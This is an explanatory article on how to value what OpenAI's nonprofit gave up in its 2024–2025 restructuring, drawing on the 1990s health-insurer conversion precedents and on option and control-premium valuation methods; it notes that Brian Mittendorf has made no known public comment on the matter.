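# Brian Mittendorf on what OpenAI's nonprofit was owed in its restructuring

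## Brian Mittendorf and his comments on OpenAI's nonprofit

Brian Mittendorf is a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who specialises in the finances of nonprofit organisations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, a tax-exempt charity with a stated public purpose. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. OpenAI reworked that arrangement in 2024 and 2025, and the charity gave up its claim on the largest future profits and received shares. It is hard to tell whether the shares were worth what the charity gave up. In late 2024 the news site Transformer reported, in *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, that even valuation experts could not say whether the right sum was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

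Reporters often ask Mittendorf about charities' finances, but searches found no quotation, article or interview in which he discusses OpenAI. The searches paired his name with the Associated Press, Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, The Conversation, the Tax Chats podcast and social media. They could have missed a brief remark in a long newspaper story or podcast. The available evidence gives no basis for attributing to him a figure for what the nonprofit was owed, a view on how to price control and capped returns, an opinion on whether the health-insurer conversions of the 1990s are a good guide, or any change of mind.

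The experts who spoke publicly were mostly nonprofit lawyers. For example, in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (2024), Thalia Beaty of the Associated Press quoted Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at the firm Venable. Horwitz also wrote on the subject with two other nonprofit law specialists, Ellen Aprill and Rose Chan Loui.

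### Mittendorf's work

Mittendorf earned his doctorate at Ohio State in 2002, taught at Yale's School of Management until 2009 and then returned to Ohio State. His curriculum vitae, Ohio State University's *Brian Mittendorf*, shows that he has held the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting since 2023, with a courtesy appointment in the university's college of public affairs, and that he became an editor of *The Accounting Review* the same year. He is a certified public accountant and teaches a course on reading the financial statements of nonprofit and governmental organisations, having taught a similar one at Yale.

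Mittendorf's refereed articles are mainly about supply chains, pricing between firms and what companies choose to disclose. A smaller group deals with charities: how donors rely on accounting numbers, how nonprofits measure the performance of managers who are concerned about their careers, and how corporate insiders use tax-favoured gifts of stock. In 2022 he and two co-authors sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a comment on its proposed insider-trading rule, and they wrote for *The NonProfit Times* about regulators' interest in stock donations.

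His writing for a general audience is largely about donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into one of these accounts at a charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. His contributor page at The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Brian Mittendorf*, includes articles on the funds' gifts to politically active charities, the non-cash assets donated to them and regulators' attempts to catch up. In 2018 he called on the organisations that run the funds to release their data.

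Mittendorf's closest scholarly work to the subject of OpenAI is *Beyond Profits*, which he published in *The Accounting Review* in 2019 with Anil Arya and Ram Ramanan. It is about the rise of "dual-purpose" organisations, which pursue a social aim alongside profit, and the consequences for disclosure. OpenAI adopted its own hybrid form that same year. The article does not indicate his view of OpenAI's restructuring, because it appeared five years earlier and deals with disclosure rather than what a charity should receive when it gives up rights in a business.

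The curriculum vitae lists no work on OpenAI either, but its newest dated entries are from 2023, the year before the restructuring became public.

### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2024

OpenAI changed form in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, that "we'd reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit". OpenAI became a stack of linked entities, with the charity at the top, whose board oversaw everything, and a limited liability company at the bottom, which ran the business. Investors and employees held rights to a capped portion of the company's profits instead of ordinary shares.

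The ceiling was the profit cap: the most that an investor could ever receive, set at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. Someone who put in $1 million could take out $100 million and no more. Whatever remained after investors had reached their caps, the residual profits, belonged to the nonprofit. If *I* is the amount invested, *m* the cap multiple and *P* the total profit available to pay out, then in the simplest version of the arrangement:

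- investors receive *P*, up to a maximum of *m* × *I*;
- the nonprofit receives *P* − *m* × *I* if that is positive, and otherwise nothing.

On a $1 million investment, a payout of $80 million would all go to the investor, while a payout of $150 million would leave $50 million for the nonprofit.

The sums get very large when *I* is all of OpenAI's funding. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024), in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control*, assumed a round $10 billion of investment and calculated that OpenAI would have to make $1 trillion before the nonprofit received any of it. They applied the multiple of 100 to every investor, including Microsoft, which had by then invested $13 billion. Piper writes only that it covered most investors. The difference matters because the threshold is proportional to the multiple. If a hypothetical multiple of 20 applied to all $10 billion,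 residual profits would begin at $200 billion.

OpenAI's founders set the cap this high so that it would limit investors' returns only if the company built something that transformed the economy. Very few investments return 100 times the stake, so in most outcomes an investor would do about as well as in a normal company. If OpenAI did transform the economy, Piper explains, the founders wanted most of the gain to go to humanity at large rather than to early investors. The nonprofit therefore held a claim that would probably pay nothing but might conceivably pay trillions.

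OpenAI stated in a tax filing that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, which does not fit this picture well. Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's nonprofit programme, told Transformer that this likely meant the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. But under the formula above, the nonprofit's share would pass half once total profits exceeded twice the investors' combined caps. The two accounts are compatible if the filing described only a particular year, when no investor was near a cap, but that is a guess.

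The nonprofit's board could direct the business regardless of the nonprofit's share of the profits. OpenAI warned investors in writing that the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Horwitz told Transformer that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" its legal arrangements to protect the nonprofit's ultimate control.

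The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back. Over the following year, new directors replaced most of the board. The nonprofit kept its legal right to control the company, but the episode showed how hard that right was to use. A year later, Chan Loui speculated that the nonprofit might already have lost control in practice.

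It is also unclear who owned the technology. According to Transformer, the for-profit company held the intellectual property. Piper counts much of it among the nonprofit's assets but notes that the exact amount is confidential, and Beaty treats the division as an open question. If Transformer is right, the nonprofit's wealth consisted almost entirely of its control and its rights to profit, neither of which was cash. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Investors had valued the business it controlled at $157 billion a few months earlier.

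The plan that the press reported in autumn 2024 and OpenAI announced that December would have taken control and residual profits away from the nonprofit. The business would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and its investors would have held ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange. It would have pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education, according to the December announcement as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

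Investors had pressed for the change. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in 2024 reportedly did so on condition that OpenAI convert within two years or repay them, with 9% interest according to Transformer. Nonetheless, in May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision he attributed to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI still went ahead with the planned change to the nonprofit's financial stake. In the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit exchanged its residual profits for what OpenAI calls "conventional equity", which rises and falls in value with everyone else's shares.

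## The fair-market-value rule and the health-insurer precedents

A charity may sell a claim on future profits but may not give it away. As Beaty explains, tax law requires donated money and property to stay in the charitable sector, so a business that leaves the sector must generally pay a charity the fair market value of what it takes. Fair market value is the price an informed, willing buyer and seller would agree on when neither is under pressure to deal. If OpenAI's investors had obtained the nonprofit's residual profits for less, they would have received a gift at the public's expense.

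Under a related rule, a charity's directors and officers can take reasonable pay for their work but no share of its earnings or assets. Lawyers call a breach private inurement. Conversions make private inurement especially tempting because a lot of property changes hands at once and directors and officers often negotiate the terms.

The charity is due the value at the time of the conversion, which may be far more than donors gave. A common justification is that tax breaks help a nonprofit grow, and in exchange the nonprofit promises to return its wealth to charitable use if it ever becomes an ordinary company. *Department of Corporations*, a 1994 article in the *California Regulatory Law Reporter*, summarises this argument as made by Consumers Union, a group that campaigned on health-insurer conversions in the 1990s.

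### How a conversion works

The board starts the process by deciding that the change would serve the charity's purpose. Andrew Steinberg, the Venable lawyer, told Beaty that regulators care more about how a board reached its decision than about whether it chose the best option. They often defer to the board if none of its directors stands to gain.

Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a charity to notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the normal course of its activities. Appraisers, usually investment bankers, estimate what the assets are worth, and the regulator may hire its own experts to check. The buyer or the new company pays that amount, in cash or shares, to the original charity or to a new foundation with a similar purpose. The regulator reviews the terms and can object or negotiate.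 If the charity's purpose is changing too, a court typically has to approve.

Delaware had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there. Its attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California also had authority, because OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its assets there and the state's charity law extends to organisations incorporated elsewhere.

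California's attorney general had less power over OpenAI's restructuring than over a hospital sale. Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a charity that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent to a sale, while section 5913 requires only notice for other charities. The state also accepted a looser test than fair market value. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the attorney general agreed not to object partly on the basis that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

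The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must ensure that a tax-exempt organisation's assets remain in charitable use. Horwitz and colleagues add that a state attorney general or a court could authorise another charity to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

### Book value and market value

The nonprofit's accounts are almost no use for setting the price. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* that the nonprofit's tax return for 2023 listed net assets of $21 million. The business it controlled was valued at $157 billion, about 7,500 times as much.

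The gap is so large because the two figures measure different things. Accountants generally record assets at what an organisation paid for them and subtract its debts. OpenAI's nonprofit did not buy its control of the company or its right to the residual profits, so neither would add much to its balance sheet, however valuable they became.

But $157 billion is the price of the whole business, and investors had a large claim on that. Horwitz and colleagues say the nonprofit was not entitled to all of it. They say it was owed its ownership share of the for-profit business, compensation for giving up control, and the value of its right to future profits, the last of which they thought might be the hardest to value. Valuation experts could not choose between $1 billion and $100 billion, but both figures are well above book value and well below the price of the whole business.

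### Blue Cross of California

Horwitz and colleagues cite as a precedent the nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit in the 1990s. Their example is Blue Cross of California, which at first paid nothing to convert.

In 1991 Blue Cross proposed moving 90% of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. A nonprofit health plan that converted to a for-profit owed its full value to charity, but Blue Cross maintained that this was a restructuring rather than a conversion, since the nonprofit still existed as WellPoint's parent. After more than a year of negotiation, the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, accepted this argument and approved the deal without requiring a charitable payment.

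WellPoint's shares went on sale in January 1993. Blue Cross sold almost 20% of the company for $517 million and kept the rest in a special class of stock with ten votes a share. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported before the sale that this would leave Blue Cross with 98% of the votes.

The sale also put a market price on WellPoint. At $517 million for a fifth of the company, the four-fifths that Blue Cross kept was worth roughly $2.1 billion. That August, Blue Cross agreed to give charity $100 million over 20 years, or $5 million a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the payments had a present value of about $53 million, less than 3% of the value of the stake Blue Cross kept.

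Gary Mendoza, who had become the state's corporations commissioner, wanted far more. The state now argued that Blue Cross, as a tax-exempt organisation, had to compensate Californians for the full value of its assets, including its WellPoint shares. In May 1994 Blue Cross offered to put 22.5% of its stake into a foundation and then pledged another $100 million to health charities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994). The department valued the whole stake at $2.5 billion that year, so the offered shares would have been worth about $560 million.

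On 12 September, Consumers Union and two dozen other groups petitioned the department to order Blue Cross to hand over the full $2.5 billion. Three days later Blue Cross promised $2.1 billion. Consumers Union still objected that nobody had adequately verified how much of Blue Cross's property had gone to WellPoint, and that Blue Cross wanted its own directors to run the new foundation.

The final figure was over $3.2 billion, which endowed the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation in 1996. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) records that the department hired independent consultants to help with the valuation and that the foundations received a mix of cash and shares.

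Applying the law does not normally produce this result. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* credits it largely to WellPoint's political blunders, which included insulting a leading legislator and irritating the governor. In Nevada, regulators failed to value the local Blue Cross plan before its assets left the state, and a children's health foundation there got $1.5 million.

Critics later complained that investors in the converted companies had done even better than the charities. WellPoint's share price tripled in the years after the conversion, and its 2004 merger with the insurer Anthem was priced at $21 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthem, WellPoint Merger Is Complete*. These gains are weak evidence that the foundations were underpaid. A fair price can look low later if the shares rise, but the buyers also took the risk that they would fall. WellPoint had also bought several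 other insurers by 2004, so the $21 billion covered a much larger company.

The foundations also received some of the gains. By the time Governing reported on them, they had given away more than $600 million and still held over $4 billion. A charity that takes stock benefits from later gains, as OpenAI's nonprofit would, but the same amount in cash would have been safer if WellPoint had failed.

### An underpriced sale and a refused one

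Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California with 800,000 members, became a for-profit company in 1991. The investment bank Salomon Brothers valued it at $250 million to $300 million, and outsiders offered between $130 million and $300 million. The board accepted $127 million from a group of insiders that included its chairman. If Salomon's valuation was right, charity lost at least $123 million.

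The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) cited Health Net as an example of self-dealing when it rejected a much larger deal, the sale of CareFirst to WellPoint. CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross company serving Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. WellPoint, by then an established for-profit insurer, had agreed to buy it for $1.3 billion and later raised the price to $1.37 billion in cash.

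Maryland law told the regulator to ensure that charity received fair value and listed factors to consider, including earnings, market value, net assets and any control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to direct a company. The investment bank Blackstone tried four methods for the state in August 2002:

| Method | Estimated value of CareFirst |
|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow: expected future cash, reduced to its value today | $1.35–1.75 billion |
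| Discounted cash flow plus half of the gains WellPoint expected from combining the companies | $1.68–2.25 billion |
| Share prices of similar companies, plus a control premium | $1.38–1.89 billion |
| Prices paid in similar takeovers | $1.50–1.80 billion |

The market then fell, and comparable insurers went from trading at 17.1 times their expected earnings in August to 13.3 times by February 2003. Blackstone reduced its estimate to between $1.45 billion and $1.65 billion, still more than WellPoint was offering.

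Commissioner Steven Larsen treated even that range as a minimum. CareFirst had invited bids without first obtaining a valuation. A rival bidder, Trigon, was willing to pay more, but CareFirst bargained over board seats and executives' roles instead of asking it to raise its price. The original deal also included $68 million for executives, money that WellPoint would otherwise have paid for the company. CareFirst's bankers told the board that the price was fair, but most of their $13 million fee depended on reaching that conclusion.

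Larsen rejected the sale in March 2003. He thought bankers' formulas could show that an offer was too low but could not establish the full market price, so he wanted a competitive auction to determine it. Such rejections were unusual. Gray (2003), in *In This Issue*, counted conversions in more than a dozen states and rejections in two, Maryland and Kansas.

### How well the comparison fits OpenAI

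Blue Cross of California, like OpenAI's nonprofit, sat above a for-profit business with outside investors and held nearly all the voting power. It first argued that it owed nothing because the charity still existed, but that defence failed. A Missouri insurer that had moved about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary also lost in court when regulators later sought the charitable assets, and its settlement created a foundation with stock later worth about $400 million. These cases are good support for the view that OpenAI's nonprofit was owed compensation even if it continued to exist.

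The health-insurer precedents are much less useful for working out how much OpenAI's nonprofit was owed. Everyone involved in the CareFirst deal agreed that 100% of the company's value belonged to the public, so the regulator only had to value the company as a whole. The nonprofit's financial claim on OpenAI covered only the residual profits, which had to be valued separately from the investors' capped share.

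Blue Cross also had a share price, so regulators could multiply what the public paid for WellPoint stock by the number of shares. OpenAI's residual profits had no comparable market, and the $157 billion valuation came from a funding round in which investors reportedly required a conversion. Those investors may have paid for shares they expected to become uncapped. If so, the price of their stake already included part of what the nonprofit was about to give up.

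Mendoza had another advantage because WellPoint's conversion needed his approval. California's attorney general could object to OpenAI's plans, but the notice rule did not give him the same veto.

A health foundation can use its money to buy at least some of the care that a nonprofit insurer might have provided. Consultants for Maryland estimated that a $1 billion endowment would supply about $40 million a year, which, with federal matching funds, could extend public health insurance to between 17,000 and 32,000 adults. It is harder to say what OpenAI's nonprofit could buy to replace control of a leading AI company.

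### Whether a charity can sell its purpose

Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui say that the board's first duty is to protect the nonprofit's purpose, and they do not think a good price is enough. The board could decide that separating from the business was the best way to protect that purpose, but it would then also have to secure adequate compensation.

Chan Loui and Horwitz made a stronger case in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They wrote that a court could allow a change of purpose only if it found that the existing purpose had become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose would then have to be as near as possible to the old one, under the doctrine of *cy pres*. Further conditions were fair market value and a board on which most members had no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners.

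OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. That purpose is plainly lawful, and a charity that says it needs more money can hardly claim to have too much. OpenAI's only remaining argument was that the purpose had become impracticable because investors would not fund AGI research under nonprofit control. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win a race. They also thought that grants for health care and education, which OpenAI proposed in December 2024, were too far from the original purpose.

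According to a 2025 ProMarket article by Chan Loui, OpenAI's position was that it was changing the nonprofit's activities but keeping its purpose. She considered this plausible for a charity with general aims, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation supports the company more than she allows. It mentions "conducting and/or funding" AI research and permits work on safety policy and education. None of the passages she quotes requires the nonprofit to control a company. A foundation that paid for independent AI safety research could fit that text reasonably well, but a general health-care foundation would be much harder to defend.

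CareFirst is the closest insurer precedent on this point, because Larsen considered the mission separately from the price. The company's founding documents committed it to providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense", and he found that its directors had not considered how a sale would affect that commitment. This failure was "alone enough" for him to refuse the sale. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) notes that his staff reviewed more than 10,000 pages of board papers and found no discussion of the directors' duty to the mission.

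Larsen also rejected CareFirst's claim that it had to convert to raise capital, but that part of his reasoning applies poorly to OpenAI. CareFirst was financially strong and could pay for its planned spending as a nonprofit. OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, and Chan Loui reports that it might have had to return $20 billion of its April 2025 funding if it didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's need for money was more credible, although investors' demands would not by themselves make the nonprofit's purpose impracticable.

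The May 2025 decision to leave the nonprofit in control avoided the hardest version of this dispute, but the nonprofit and the attorneys general still had to decide how many shares were enough to replace the nonprofit's residual profits.

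## How capped profits and control can be priced

Horwitz and colleagues divided the nonprofit's claim into an ownership share, a right to future profits, and control of the business. Mittendorf is not known to have estimated the value of any of these. Others have tried to price all three, and a 2026 trial revealed some figures they had to guess.

### The nonprofit's ordinary share

The ownership share looks like the smallest part. In spring 2026 Elon Musk, an early donor to the nonprofit, took OpenAI and Microsoft to trial in Oakland over OpenAI's shift toward profit-making. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a 2023 agreement gave the nonprofit its own capped claim alongside the investors. The agreement counted the intellectual property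 the nonprofit had contributed as a $60.8 million investment and allowed the nonprofit to receive up to 100 times that amount, or $6.08 billion.

OpenAI had to distribute about $275 billion to satisfy every capped claim, with 2.2% going to the nonprofit and $92 billion to Microsoft. Schizer asked whether Microsoft had really contributed 15 times as much as the nonprofit. The $60.8 million figure matters a lot because, with a multiple of 100, every extra $1 million in the valuation of the intellectual property would have added $100 million to the nonprofit's claim. OpenAI's expert witness answered that without outside investors the nonprofit would have owned more of a much smaller business, according to techyes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby*.

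### Residual profits as an option

With *D* for the total profit that OpenAI ever distributes, and *I* and *m* again for the capped investment and the cap multiple, the residual profits fit on one line:

max(0, *D* − *m* × *I*)

A call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, pays out the same way. If the fixed price is $50 and the share trades at $80, the holder gains $30 by using the option. If it trades at $40, the holder leaves the option unused and gets nothing. For the nonprofit, *D* corresponds to the share price and *m* × *I* to the fixed price.

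Options are worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart, even if the average stays the same. Suppose the caps add up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were certain to distribute $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing. If OpenAI had an even chance of distributing $2 trillion or nothing, the average would still be $1 trillion, but the nonprofit's expected payment would be $500 billion. Rob Wiblin made this point in a 2024 interview with Chan Loui on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said a guaranteed $200 billion would leave the nonprofit with almost nothing, whereas a 1% chance of $100 trillion would make its claim worth about $1 trillion.

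A more modest example uses invented probabilities and the same $1 trillion threshold, which comes from $10 billion of investment and a 100-times cap. In this example, OpenAI has a 2% chance of distributing $10 trillion and otherwise never distributes more than $1 trillion. The nonprofit receives $9 trillion in the good outcome, so the expected value of its claim is 2% of that, or $180 billion. If the money arrives in 15 years and a buyer discounts future payments at 10% a year, the claim is worth $180 billion ÷ 1.10¹⁵, or about $43 billion today.

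| Change to the example | Expected payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 billion | $43 billion |
| 1% chance of the good outcome | $90 billion | $22 billion |
| 5% chance of the good outcome | $450 billion | $108 billion |
| Good outcome of $2 trillion | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $180 billion | $87 billion |
| Discount rate of 20% | $180 billion | $12 billion |
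| Caps total $275 billion | $195 billion | $47 billion |
| Caps start at $275 billion and rise 20% a year for 15 years | $115 billion | $28 billion |

Nobody can observe the probability or the size of the good outcome, and moderate changes to them move the estimated value from $5 billion to more than $100 billion. That helps explain why the valuation experts gave such a wide range.

Lowering the caps from a total of $1 trillion to $275 billion adds less than $4 billion, because $10 trillion is so far above both totals. The caps matter much more when distributions are smaller. A 20% chance of distributing exactly $1 trillion adds nothing if the caps total $1 trillion, but if they total $275 billion, it adds $145 billion, worth about $35 billion today.

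People also disagree most about the extreme outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, called a projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly". He still thought most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. An investor who thought the good outcome in the example was ten times less likely would cut the $43 billion to about $4 billion.

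Appraisers do price claims like this. In the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit received a warrant, a right to more shares that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit's rights to further shares had a stated value of $26.8 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

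### The investors' actual caps

The $1 trillion threshold was too high. OpenAI (2019) negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected caps after the first round to be lower than 100 times the investment. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

Chan Loui still believed in 2024 that Microsoft's multiple was 100. But Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out at the trial, set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, a multiple of about seven. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in his testimony and added that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire. The jury later sided with Altman over Musk,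 as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

Residual profits therefore began at about $275 billion, before counting any money that OpenAI raised after the 2023 agreement. But the caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, and Schizer testified that the increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual. At that rate, a cap would double in under four years, and $275 billion would grow to $4.2 trillion after 15 years if OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime. Unless the value of OpenAI's profits also grew by 20% a year, the nonprofit would fall further short of the threshold.

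By October 2025 OpenAI's value had passed the total cap on investors' profits, at least on paper. OpenAI estimated that a 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. One 20% increase would have raised the 2023 caps to $330 billion. If OpenAI had distributed $500 billion under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received the remaining $170 billion.

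That calculation leaves out newer investors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* mentions $26.6 billion that investors in the two latest rounds could reportedly reclaim if the nonprofit kept control. A hypothetical five-times cap on that money would reduce the nonprofit's $170 billion to $37 billion. Neither figure is a full valuation, because the chance of further growth would make the nonprofit's claim worth more and the rising caps would make it worth less.

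Chan Loui took investors' eagerness to remove the caps as evidence that they expected to exceed them. "If they thought that was enough, they wouldn't bother to argue about it", she told Wiblin. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), she went further and inferred that they expected to make far more than $1 trillion. The trial figures support only her first inference, because an investor with a seven-times cap could reach it if the company became very successful without transforming the economy.

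If Altman's reason for dropping the caps is correct, the residual is worth less. In a letter that Obsolete quotes, he wrote that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". With several strong competitors, a $10 trillion payout is less likely.

Investors can also get around a profit cap. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that big technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for strategic reasons and can profit from them through commercial contracts. OpenAI's payments to a partner under such a contract are costs, so they never become part of *D*. GeekWire cites a report that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft under their newer deal could reach $38 billion.

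Weiss adds that capped investors are likely to avoid financial risks because they have less to gain from them. The nonprofit's residual claim benefits most from those risks, so its value depended partly on who ran the company.

### The 50% estimate

Chan Loui read the nonprofit's tax filing to mean that it was entitled to at most half of future profits. If so, and if nothing else counted, its share could be worth no more than half of $157 billion, which Transformer put at $78.5 billion. Chan Loui was still using "50ish%" in her interview with Wiblin, though she said she was no expert on valuation.

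A fixed percentage is a poor match for the payout rules, because the nonprofit's share rises with the total payout. On the trial figures, before any increase in the caps, the nonprofit would have received 2.2% of a $275 billion payout, half of a $538 billion payout and 97% of a $10 trillion payout. The $78.5 billion is a sensible ceiling only for someone who gives very little weight to the largest payouts.

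### The price of control

Investment bankers typically value control at 20% to 40% of a company, according to Horwitz and colleagues. For a company worth $157 billion, that is $31.4 billion to $62.8 billion.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, reached a similar figure in autumn 2024. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, he gave the normal range as 20% to 30%, sometimes higher, and applied 20% to a valuation of $150 billion to get $30 billion. He was still asking for at least that much the following January, in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025).

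Weissman thought the figure should be higher. In an ordinary takeover, one profit-seeking owner replaces another. OpenAI's new controllers would be replacing a charity, so they had more to gain from changing how the company was run. He also wanted the nonprofit to be paid for its lost residual profits on top of the $30 billion.

The usual percentages for control premiums come from deals in which one buyer gets the power to run a company. Wiblin imagined auctioning control of OpenAI to Microsoft, Google or a government, and expected bids well above the normal premium. Chan Loui replied that after the conversion there might be no majority owner at all. Investors would still gain as a group from removing the charity's power, but past takeovers are a poor guide to how much.

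It is also unclear what the percentage applies to. Horwitz and colleagues apply it to the whole company, while Chan Loui told Wiblin she assumed it was added to the value of a share. If the nonprofit owned half of a $157 billion company, her assumption would reduce the range to $15.7 billion to $31.4 billion.

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI included its board's power to decide when the company had reached AGI, which has no equivalent in a normal takeover. Chan Loui understood that Microsoft and the other investors would then lose their rights to later technology and the profits from it. Declaring AGI could therefore have moved a great deal of money to the nonprofit, regardless of the profit caps. But Musk's lawyer pointed out at the trial that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, so the power may have been worth less than she supposed.

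### Counting the same value twice

Adding up the separate estimates can easily produce too high a total. Half of the company at $78.5 billion, a control premium of $62.8 billion and the $43 billion from the worked example come to about $184 billion, which is more than the $157 billion at which investors had valued the entire company.

Residual profits are already part of the nonprofit's share of future profits, so adding them to a 50% profit share counts them twice. Control overlaps with both, since one reason to buy control is to remove the caps and keep the residual profits. The $157 billion price was already based on OpenAI escaping the nonprofit, as Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* notes, so adding a premium for the nonprofit's departure would count it twice.

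A better method is to compare what the company is worth with and without the nonprofit in charge. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with invented numbers, in which OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and $100 billion without it. A new company buys OpenAI with 40% of its own shares. The nonprofit exchanges an asset worth $30 billion for shares worth $40 billion, and the new company's other owners get $60 billion for nothing. The example leaves out the claims of existing investors, but it includes the value of control only once, as part of the $70 billion increase.

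It does not settle who should get the increase. The economist Luigi Zingales told Chan Loui on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that the charity should get all of the existing value and probably at least a fraction of what new investment adds. An even split in the example would give the nonprofit $65 billion, while a 40% control premium on the original $30 billion would bring it to only $42 billion.

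The gain from removing the nonprofit was probably large. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that ending the nonprofit's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors. But the method requires a price for OpenAI with the nonprofit still in charge, and the 2024 funding round did not provide one.

### Whether control needs its own payment

Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the valuation, but she thought the nonprofit should benefit from the change in control. Chan Loui and Horwitz believed the law required compensation for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control and the company's dedication to charitable purposes. According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit's own lawyers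 agreed that it should receive a control premium but had not settled on an amount.

Chan Loui and Horwitz have the better argument if appraisers treat the nonprofit's share like a passive investor's. A willing seller would not give away the power to run a company, and Maryland's law on insurer conversions listed a control premium among the things a regulator should consider. Blackistone's position makes more sense if the valuation of the share already reflects control, because a separate payment for control would then be another case of double counting.

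### What control was worth to the charity

Fair market value depends partly on what buyers will pay, and control may have been worth much more to the nonprofit than to any buyer. Chan Loui told Wiblin that the nonprofit mattered because it sat in the middle of a company developing AGI and could make sure the work was safe. Outside OpenAI, it would be a typical corporate foundation making grants. She said the value of its position was "not a numerical amount".

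Wiblin doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would buy as much influence. Foundations working on AI had found it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars, and much of the important work happens inside companies and governments. A foundation that cannot find good uses for its first $40 billion would gain little from another $40 billion. He did note that some technical safety research now needs expensive computing, so a foundation could usefully spend tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

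Zingales thought that the nonprofit's control could cost investors money only by stopping them from doing something very profitable but bad for humanity. The charity most needs control in those cases. His claim is too strong, since a cautious board could also block harmless products, and investors may dislike uncertainty about what a board will do. But if he is even partly right, a high price for control suggests that the buyers may plan to do profitable things that harm humanity.

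The nonprofit should refuse to sell if no buyer will pay enough to make up for the damage to its mission. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of this argument in which regulators should not allow a sale at any price, because running OpenAI is much closer to creating beneficial AI than spending $40 billion on worthy AI causes is.

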